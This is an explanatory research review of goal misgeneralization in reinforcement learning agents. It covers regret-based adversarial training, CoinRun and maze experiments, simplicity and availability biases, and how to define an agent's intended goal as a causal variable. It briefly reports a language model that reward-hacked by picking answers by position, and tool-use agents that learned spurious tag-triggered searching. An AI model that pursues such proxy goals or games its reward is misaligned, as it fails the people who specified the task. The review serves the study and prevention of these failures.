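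An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret would do worse. When the minimax study tested one, usually about 80 percent of the levels it stored were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary generator's levels. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

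The researchers tested the theory in three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and included 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. Standard training drew levels at random from the fixed mix.

| Task | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which standard training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
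| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

These shares amount to many levels. Standard training in the corner task used about 6,100 rounds of 256 mazes each, or about 1.6 million mazes. At an α of 1 percent, about 16,000 of these had randomly placed cheese, and the agent still learned to go to the corner.

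The share needed also depends on how the agent perceives the level. In the dish task, the researchers repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input and put the cheese's position in only one, to make the dish the easier target. When the dish also had only one layer, standard training was fairly robust even at small values of α.

How the distinguishing levels vary also matters. In one variant of the corner task, these levels had cheese only within a square region around the corner. Agents given standard training did badly when the cheese was elsewhere, whatever the region's size. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues placed coins at random in the last 20 percent of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The possible positions were 10 percentage points apart, so about two-thirds of the training levels had the coin away from the end, which made α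 large despite the narrow range.

The researchers compared standard training with two adversarial methods:

- **PLR⊥** (robust prioritized level replay) generates levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps up to 4,096 levels with the highest regret. The agent trains only on these.
- **ACCEL** also makes copies of the stored levels with small random changes. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but never the cheese.

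In the corner task, every version of both methods avoided misgeneralization at an α of 1 percent. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three tasks at every positive α, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least robust. Some trained agents in the corner task still had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect the cheese.

When the researchers allowed edits to move the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with an α of 0. Such an edit is the intervention do(cheese position = x), and it creates combinations that the generator never produces.

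The adversarial methods took about twice as much computing time as standard training in the two cheese tasks, so the researchers also tried longer standard training in the dish task. At an α of 0.1 percent, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps, as Theorem 1 would suggest if longer training lowers ε. At smaller values of α, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match the results of most adversarial versions after 200 million.

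### When the agent makes the same mistake every time

The exact regret values came from programs that solved every level. For Keys and Chests, that meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. In complex environments, nobody can compute exact regret, because that requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. A practical estimate uses the agent's own record:

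estimated regret = highest return the agent has ever had in the level − its latest average return there

This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training and the adversary no longer favoured levels that distinguish the two goals. The following figures are invented and count only opened chests, not the time the agent took.

| Level | Best possible | Agent's best so far | Latest average | True regret | Estimated regret |
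|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If an agent wastes its time on keys in every attempt, there is no better attempt to compare with, so the estimate shows no shortfall. The researchers explain that a high return is unlikely to occur by chance where chests are scarce. In the two cheese tasks, by contrast, the mouse can stumble on the cheese early in training, which provides a good result for comparison. The researchers suspect that ACCEL did even worse than PLR⊥ because its greater flexibility let it follow the biased estimates further.

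A popular alternative to regret has a similar problem. It scores each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent never solves. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this because some of those levels are difficult but possible. A mouse that always ignores cheese outside the corner has a p of 0 in exactly the levels that could correct it. The same paper describes estimating regret directly by training a new agent to solve each level, but this takes a lot of compute.

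Supervised learning offers a close parallel. In active learning, a model selects new examples for people to label, usually those on which it is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows in a simple classification problem that this strategy fails when the training data contain a spurious correlation. The model is confident and wrong about many examples that break the correlation, so it never selects them for labeling.

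### Someone has to supply the levels and the rewards

Designers who use minimax regret don't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels are distinguishing. But the method assumes that they can train the agent on those levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on them.

Both assumptions are easy to meet in the cheese maze, because a program can put the cheese on any free square and reaching it always earns a reward of 1. In the yellow line experiment, someone would first have to decide how much reward a yellow gem should earn. The researchers acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. An adversary would then concentrate training on the levels where the reward is least reliable.

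Designers must also think of the right kind of variation. Shah and colleagues stress that this is hard because so many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings, and kept booking them during the pandemic, when the user wanted video calls. Varying only the restaurants and friends in training would not have exposed the mistake.

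### Learning two reward functions and choosing one

Another approach accepts that the training data fit several goals and tries to list them. Armstrong and colleagues did this for CoinRun in four steps:

1. An agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, and the researchers recorded which situations earned a reward.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right. It saved pictures from the first 50 steps and received no rewards.
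3. An algorithm called ACE compared the new pictures with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person could look at one typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and choose the one that showed the intended goal.

The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward. Afterward, it collected the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. An agent that maximized the average of both candidates, without any human choice, reached 65.42 percent. Unlike the standard agent, the agent with the chosen reward also turned back for coins it had passed.

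The new pictures are needed because the original levels fit both reward functions equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a similar method for classifiers, which looks for several classifiers that fit the training data but make different predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting. If those examples had the same perfect correlation as the training data, the classifiers would make the same predictions on them. In CoinRun, the pictures of coins in the middle of a level provided the combinations missing from the original levels, and the person's choice provided the missing reward.

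This approach requires much less from the designers than a correct reward in every distinguishing level, but the comparison with the standard agent favours it, because only the ACE agent was trained in the new setting. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard to tell how well it would find the right candidates elsewhere. A single choice between two candidates is enough only if one of them is right. In an example by Shah and colleagues, an assistant watches a user choose flights twice and tries to infer how the user weighs price, stops and night travel. A large fraction of possible weightings fit both choices, including one in which the user likes expensive night flights.

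Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the functions' outputs differ. They warn that requiring all the functions to agree could make a system too cautious, since almost any action will conflict with at least one of them, while weighting the functions by plausibility makes the result depend heavily on the weights.

### Identifying a goal and learning it

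Even when the data identify the intended goal, whether a network learns it depends on how training searches for a solution and when it stops. In the corner task at an α of 1 percent, the levels identified the cheese as the goal, because a mouse lost reward by going to the corner. Standard training still produced a mouse that went there.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this can happen in a simple classification problem. Each example is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and its label depends on whether the first two values differ. The shortcut is to copy the third value, which matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples, so λ plays the role of α. The labels contain no errors, so the correct rule fits every example.

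The theorem covers a small network trained on fresh examples at every step, with λ shrinking fast enough as d grows. By the end of training, the network is right on almost all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all where it fails. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut. Preliminary evidence suggests that if λ stays constant, the network can eventually learn the correct rule, but it also keeps the shortcut.

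A network can also get the exceptions right without learning the rule behind them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that image classifiers use a shared rule for examples that fit a spurious correlation, but fit the exceptions one by one. A fixed disturbance to the images changed predictions far more often for the exceptions than for the other examples. Giving the detected exceptions more weight in training, much as a regret-seeking adversary does with rare levels, raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of bird pictures from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. Memorizing individual levels is an unlikely explanation for the corner task, where standard training kept drawing new mazes, but it is possible in CoinRun, where the agent trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels.

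Even when the data are enough to identify the stable feature, finding it may be too hard. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which an exhaustive search could recover the stable feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, and the maze tasks are not that hard, since ACCEL solved them.

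Zhou and colleagues also show that the number of training environments matters less than how differently the misleading feature behaves in them. If it behaves the same way in all of them, even unlimited data may not identify the stable feature. In one version of their model, doubling the difference cuts the data needed to a quarter. They recommend measuring this difference before blaming the training algorithm. By that test, the coin agent failed because the misleading feature varied too little across its levels, while the corner agent with 16,000 informative mazes had a problem with learning.

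## Why does the network learn one correlated feature and not the other?

In the original coin levels, running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the causal graph gives no reason to expect an agent to learn one goal rather than the other. Yet Langosco and colleagues saw the same proxy goals when they repeated training with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run. The explanation must therefore come from the network and how it learns.

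### Simplicity, density and availability

Langosco and colleagues expected networks to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or "denser", meaning the agent achieves them more often. Collecting keys, for example, is denser than opening chests. But keys earn no reward, so density could only strengthen the agent's preference for them indirectly, perhaps by leading the critic to predict a higher return after each key.

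A forum post from the same year, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggested that training might favor simpler goals because they should fix fewer of the network's weights. In a network with three weights, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to land on the surface. The post included no experiment, and neither did a commenter's reply that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

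Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give simplicity a measurable form. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels:

total cost = L + N × D

Describing the training labels with a rule takes L + ND bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.1, and the correct rule has L = 1,100 and D = 0 (invented figures). With 1,000 examples, the total is 200 bits for the shortcut and 1,100 for the correct rule. The correct rule has the smaller total only after 10,000 examples. If the shortcut matched the labels perfectly, its D would also be 0, and its total would stay smaller however many examples the network saw.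 The coin game is like this, because running to the end needs no corrections on levels with the coin at the end, however many are added.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits and found that networks switched between features as predicted. They also point out that L depends on the learning algorithm, so a rule can be simple for one network and complicated for another.

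A related idea is availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the right label. They built examples from two hidden features and made one more available by scaling it up. When both features predicted the label 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, networks relied on it even when it was less predictive than the other. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, and the network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels.

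Hermann and colleagues also trained different networks on the same data. The bias toward the more available feature grew as they added layers, and it was much weaker in networks with linear hidden units. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a two-layer linear network has no such bias, while one with a standard nonlinearity (ReLU) always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

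Available features also tend to be learned sooner. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use an approximation for very wide networks in which the error on each feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt). Here t is training time, η is the learning rate, and λ measures how strongly the network responds to the feature. If one feature's λ is ten times another's, the network has learned only 26 percent of the weaker feature by the time it has learned 95 percent of the stronger one. In their analysis, shortcut features have large values of λ because they fit most of the training examples, and they keep a larger influence on the output after training ends.

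All of these experiments used classifiers, which label examples and don't pursue anything.

### Agents trained on coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which features agents learn when they do pursue goals. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step earned a reward of −0.1. As in the yellow line experiment, an agent could find the object by its colour, its shape or both.

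They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, producing 96 two-stage agents. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with an irrelevant second object in the maze during at least one stage, for a total of 298.

The tests used 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour and two shapes that no agent had pursued in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

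An agent could have chosen erratically here, since nothing in its training determined how it should choose between two unfamiliar objects. To check, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

If object A scores 100 points higher than object B, the agent should choose A 64 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects that they had never had to choose between.

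Three patterns stood out:

- **Shape usually outweighed colour.** An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The red diamond was an exception, because the agent trained on it preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.
- **Early preferences persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
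- **A shared feature blocked new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

This effect resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later paired with the light. In the maze, an agent that already pursues red objects does fairly well when the new goal is a red cross, so it has less to gain from learning about the shape.

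### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of objects it trained on. It simulates training with ten hidden variables in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It works as follows:

1. Each colour and shape has a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of the two. The ten hidden variables determine these values.
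2. In a maze with one object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). In a test with objects a and b, the probability of choosing a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Training adjusts the hidden variables to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming too certain. Without a second object in the maze, the adjustment ends when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a target value of 1.43 and an 81 percent chance of reaching the goal.
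4. A table M, fitted to the real agents' choices, determines how much each feature's value changes. Large entries on its diagonal belong to features that gain value quickly, and the other entries describe how training on one feature spills over to another.

If g is the set of features of the training object, the value of feature f changes by

(1.43 − v_g) × (sum of M between f and each feature in g) / (sum of M over all ordered pairs of features in g, including each with itself)

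For the red cross, the entries are 8.88 for cross, 4.52 for red and −0.41 between them. Cross therefore gets (8.88 − 0.41) / (8.88 + 4.52 − 0.82), or 67 percent of the increase, and red the other 33 percent. The values below come from applying this formula to the fitted table. For simplicity, every feature starts at zero and each stage runs until the object reaches the target value.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
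|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The model reproduces all three patterns. Cross outweighs red after training on the red cross, but red outweighs diamond after training on the red diamond. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.60 when the second stage begins, so there is less value left to divide between its features, and cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The value of diamond hardly changes because the second stage provides almost no training signal to reduce it. The last two agents trained on the same two objects in different orders and ended with very different values for cross.

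On the full data, the model correctly predicted the preferred object for 87.71 percent of pairs, or 79.03 percent when Brown and Young left the chance of reaching neither object out of the comparison. A version that used only the last training stage was correct for 77.28 percent on the first measure. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to single-stage agents, it also predicted two-stage agents better than its rivals did.

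However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 87.10 percent. Order had a strong effect mainly when the two training objects shared a feature, so it accounts for little of the variation overall. The model may also not fully capture order effects.

The model has 57 fitted numbers, most of them in the table behind M. They summarize how strongly this kind of network responds to crosses or to red, but they don't explain why. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm (PPO) and one type of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

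### Why did the 2022 maze agent prefer colour?

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 agent, trained on a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young attribute their own result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the standard design for images, to favour shape over colour. But the 2022 agent also used a convolutional network, so that tendency can't be the whole explanation.

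One difference is how much of the shape the agents could see. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that shrinking the 2022 game's picture to 64 by 64 pixels made the line disappear in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. When visible, each was only one to four coloured pixels. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object had its own square of 16 by 16 pixels.

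Visibility doesn't fully explain which feature the agents learn. In the same study, researchers trained 100 agents on a yellow line in a simpler maze where both shapes were always visible. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line.

The researchers traced this to how computers store colour. A picture has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. One that uses the green channel will probably choose a green line over a yellow gem, which can look like a preference for shape. On black backgrounds, agents trained the same way split roughly evenly between red and green lines, depending on the random seed. An agent's choice between those lines accounted for 56 percent of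 the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

The color channels do not explain every result. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background, which was visible only in the red channel. The researchers therefore expected no goal misgeneralization, but when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split about evenly. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, a few had preferences that no other agent shared, such as one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

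The two sets of experiments also used different networks, backgrounds and shapes. Any of these could have contributed, and neither study varied the network design to test its effect. Research on image classifiers suggests that design alone doesn't determine which features a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disrupted the local shapes in photographs by cutting them into a grid and shuffling the pieces. On the shuffled photographs, a standard network called ResNet-50 kept 28 percent of its original accuracy if it had received basic training, and 62 percent if it had been trained with a modern procedure. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

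### Language-model agents and irrelevant tags

Language models can also learn features that are easier to use than the intended one. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The feedback was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

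The tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues is more informative about why a model learns one association and not another. In each run, they added one irrelevant tag to either all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems in training, then tested whether the tag led the agent to use the wrong tool on the other type.

The experiment used three tags that suggest searching, such as a web-index label, and three that suggest programming, such as a Python notebook header. It tested both kinds of tag on both kinds of question. The table shows how many percentage points the tags added to the rate of needless tool calls, across two test sets for each tag.

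| Tags used in training | On factual questions: extra searches | On mathematics problems: extra Python calls |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest searching | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Suggest programming | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

Training probably didn't cause the 5.2-point increase, because the tag that produced it had a similar effect on agents trained without that tag. The only clear effect appeared when the agent had learned to use the tool well and the tag suggested that tool. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence with the tool makes the shortcut possible, and that a tag whose meaning relates to the tool makes it much stronger.

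The evidence for meaning is stronger than the evidence for competence. In the left-hand column, both kinds of tag accompanied the same questions equally reliably, so the causal graph was the same. The difference probably comes from the model's earlier training text, where web labels and searching would often have appeared together. The evidence for competence compares two tasks that also differ in other ways. A better test would keep training the agent on mathematics until it improved, then check whether the programming tags began to mislead it. Each run also used a single seed, 30 training steps and the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

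The strength of the correlation mattered too. A tag that asked for the answer in a particular format raised needless searching on difficult mathematics by 21.7 points when every tagged training question was factual. The increase was 12.1 points when 90 percent were factual and 11.7 points at 80 percent, and it disappeared at 70 percent.

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for needless tool calls:

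total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of needless calls

The task reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but one needless search reduced the reward for a correct answer to 0.5. Another language model judged whether each search was necessary. With this reward, the tags that suggest searching raised needless searches by at most 0.3 points, and the agent answered about as accurately as before or better.

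The reason this worked so well is not obvious. The tag never appeared on a mathematics problem in training, so an agent that searched only when it saw the tag would have searched only on factual questions. If the judge rated those searches as necessary, the agent would have received no penalty. The judge may also have penalized searches on questions that a good model should be able to answer without them, which would have weakened the link between the tag and searching.

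### Could the graph include the network?

Someone could add the network to the causal graph by drawing arrows into the learned policy from the network design, the random seed and the earlier training stages:

```
network design, random seed, earlier training, training levels → learned policy
```

This graph represents the process of making the agent, and the graph of the game is only one part of it. Two agents can train on identical levels and still differ in every other variable.

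Earlier training can have lasting effects on a network's internal representations that don't show in its behaviour. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of image networks from the same starting weights on the same tasks in opposite orders, then gave both networks the same further training. Afterwards they performed about equally well, but their internal representations still differed according to the order of the earlier tasks.

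The larger graph would still not predict which feature the network learns. An arrow from network design to learned policy shows that changing the design can change the policy, but not whether the new agent will chase crosses or red objects. Brown and Young had to estimate that preference from the choices of hundreds of trained agents, and their estimates may not apply to another network.

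## Is the intended goal a variable in the causal graph?

The designers of the coin game wanted the agent to get the coin, and several different events in the game could count as getting it. In the graphs of the game, the coin's position has stood for this goal, although the designers did not want the coin to be in any particular place.

### Five candidates in the coin game

"The agent gets the coin" could mean any of the following:

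1. The character reaches the position that the program stores for the coin (the object).
2. The character reaches a picture of a coin on the screen (the pixels).
3. The program registers a collision between the character and the coin (contact).
4. The level ends early with the character alive (the end of the episode).
5. The agent receives a reward of 10 (the reward signal).

In every ordinary level, either all five events happen or none do, even when the coin's position is random. Training with randomly placed coins therefore teaches an agent to go for the coin, but doesn't determine which of the five events it has learned to bring about.

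Small changes to the program would separate the readings. The table shows whether an agent that goes straight to an altered coin has achieved the goal under each reading.

| Altered coin | Object | Pixels | Contact | End of episode | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible, otherwise normal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only painted on the background | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visible, but the program ignores collisions with it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
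| Pays 10, but the level continues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ends the level, but pays nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No two columns are the same, so any two readings disagree on at least one test. In the experiments described earlier, researchers used only one of these tests, the invisible coin, and they used it to count accidental contacts.

Langosco and colleagues define the intended objective as the training reward function. This is closest to the last column, but a reward function is a rule, not an event. Switching off the reward, as in the bottom row, changes that rule. By this definition, the designers would then have a new objective, and the test would not show whether the agent had learned the old one.

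The coin's position isn't on the list because the agent can't change it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove that on their measure a system is never goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If the graph shows the outcomes that an agent could pursue, it looks different from the fork drawn earlier:

```
path, wall position → reaches the end
path, coin position → touches the coin
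```

The agent's path is now a common cause of both outcomes. In the original fork, the level layout determines the positions of the wall and the coin. This explains why one path led to both in training, but the fork's nodes represent places that the goals refer to, not the goals themselves.

### Which variables are fit for causal claims?

Philosophers of science call this the problem of variable choice. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven criteria that James Woodward proposed in 2016 for choosing variables to use in causal explanations. Three of them concern interventions. It should be clear what would happen if someone set the variable, setting it should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest, and it should be possible to set it independently of the others. Another favours variables whose causal relationships remain stable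 when background conditions change.

Contact with the coin does well on stability because it brings a reward wherever the coin is, while reaching the end of the level brings one only if the coin is there. But the criteria aren't enough to choose among the five candidates. In the ordinary game, contact, the end of the episode and the reward always occur together, so nobody can set one without the others. Someone who edits the program can set each separately, and then all five candidates meet the criteria.

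Nor do the criteria always lead to a single set of variables. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, builds on a result by Peter Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, each translatable into the other. The coin levels can illustrate the point. In the earlier example, each coin was one column to the left of its wall. Someone could describe the same levels by the wall's column and the gap between wall and coin:

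gap = wall position − coin position

In this description, the gap is always 1 in training, so there is no correlation for a common cause to explain. The coin test becomes an intervention on the gap, and the agent fails because it never saw a gap other than 1, which is purely a positivity problem.

Both descriptions contain the same information, and a level editor could set either pair of variables independently. If the program finds the coin's column by subtracting one from the wall's, the gap is arguably the more natural variable, because it appears in the code. So whether the training levels contain a confounded pair of features depends partly on which description we choose.

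A more abstract variable doesn't solve the problem either. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, warns that interventionist criteria can lead to explanations so high-level that they are almost vacuous. A node labelled "the agent did what the designers wanted" would have this fault. It would cover every test in the table, but nobody could set its value without first deciding what the designers wanted.

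### Cholesterol and ambiguous interventions

A variable can have a precise value and still be a poor target for an intervention. Spirtes and Scheines use the example of total cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. It combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease in their example, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. They invent figures for the risk of heart disease at each combination of LDL and HDL levels, in two versions of the example.

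| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, do(total = medium) has no single effect. A diet that produces a medium level through high HDL brings the risk to 10 percent, and one that produces it through high LDL brings it to 80 percent. If 20 percent of the population has high HDL and 40 percent has high LDL, as Spirtes and Scheines assume, the overall risk is about 48 percent, so the same intervention could lower or raise the risk. A randomized trial would measure only the effect of the diet the researchers used, and its results wouldn't show that another diet would have had a different effect.

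In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium level of total cholesterol give a risk of 30 percent, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect of total cholesterol on this risk determinate. But in both versions, high HDL also raises the risk of another disease from 20 to 90 percent, so the effect of total cholesterol on that disease still depends on how someone sets the cholesterol level. Dong concludes more generally in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only relative to an effect of interest.

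The same holds for do(goal achieved) in the coin game. A researcher could place the coin in the character's path, move the character to the coin, or make the program register a contact that never happened. All three methods give a reward of 10 in that level, so the intervention is determinate if the effect of interest is that reward. It is not determinate if the effect of interest is what the network learns, because training makes the moves that came before a reward more likely. A coin placed in front of a running character reinforces running, while a contact registered for a character that is standing still reinforces standing still.

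An explanation of goal misgeneralization is about how achieving the goal in training affects what the agent pursues. The claim that achieving the goal causes reward in the game is clear, but the claim that achieving it in training causes the agent to pursue it is ambiguous unless we specify how the agent achieved it.

### Building the variable out of pixels

The network receives only a grid of pixels, so "the coin" can influence the agent's moves only if it is some function of those pixels. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt show how to construct such functions in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). They start with a perceiving system and one of its behaviours, such as a person's answer to a question about a picture. The visual cause of that behaviour is a variable, computed from the pixels, that contains all the causal information the image has about the behaviour. Two images have the same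 value if showing one would make the behaviour as likely as showing the other.

Grouping images by their causal effect on a behaviour normally requires experiments, because a correlation between an image and a behaviour may come from a common cause. The Causal Coarsening Theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. Researchers can first group images by how well they predict the behaviour in ordinary data, then test one image from each group and merge the groups that have the same effect. This works because, except in special cases, images in the same predictive group also have the same causal effect. A manipulator function then changes an image just enough to change the value of its visual cause.

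This gives do(coin visible = yes) a definite meaning, but only relative to a chosen behaviour. If the behaviour is a person's answer to whether the picture contains a coin, the visual cause is whether the picture looks as if it contains one. If the behaviour is the coin agent's decision to move right, the visual cause is whatever in the picture changes that decision, which may have almost nothing to do with the coin. The same method applied to the same pixels can therefore give different variables for the designers and the agent.

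The game computes the reward from its own record of where things are, so the reward has no visual cause. The agent would be rewarded for reaching an invisible coin but not for reaching a mere image of one. A variable built from pixels can therefore describe what the agent responds to, or what its designers would recognize as a coin, but never what the game rewards.

### A goal as a utility

Some researchers give goals a special place in the graph by using influence diagrams, which are causal graphs whose nodes are chance variables, decisions and utilities. The diagram leaves the rule for each decision open, and a policy fills it in. For the coin game, the designers' diagram would have an arrow from contact with the coin to utility. A diagram of what the trained agent appears to pursue would be identical, except that the arrow to utility would come from reaching the end. On this view, the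 agent's mistake is a misplaced arrow into the utility node, which can be described without a common cause.

Drawing a utility node doesn't show that it is the right one, so MacDermott and colleagues score each candidate by how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. For each level of competence at the candidate goal, they find the most random policy at that level. From these policies, they choose the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour and compare its predictions with pure guessing.

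In their example, a mouse chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best predictor also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69.

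The method can be applied to a toy version of the coin game in which the agent makes one choice, left or right. The end of the level is always on the right, and the agent always goes right. The coin is also on the right in training, but in the test it is on the left in half of the levels.

| Candidate utility | Score in training | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the end | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Get the coin | 0.69 | 0 |

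Both utilities predict the agent's behaviour perfectly in training, but in the test, anyone who assumes that the agent wants the coin will be wrong half the time, no better than guessing. The score therefore depends on both the agent and the set of levels. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and, citing the coin experiment, suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that predict behaviour only in one setting. They leave the idea to future work.

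Even unlimited random-coin levels would leave some candidates tied. In ordinary levels contact and the reward always go together, so any utility defined on the reward can also be defined on contact, and the two get the same score. More generally, a theorem in the same paper shows that if an intermediate variable carries all of the connection between an agent's decisions and a later outcome, the agent's score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues call such variables pseudo-terminal goals, because behaviour can't show that the agent wants them only as a means.

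The scores also depend on which variables the researchers include. If they allow any utility function over the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal. On a 4-by-10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded region from one square to as many as four and computed the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies did well on it, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. But the best score among all the utilities they considered stayed high, because the optimal policy headed for the nearest rewarded squares, as if only those counted. A policy can therefore be optimal for the designers' reward and still fit a narrower goal better.

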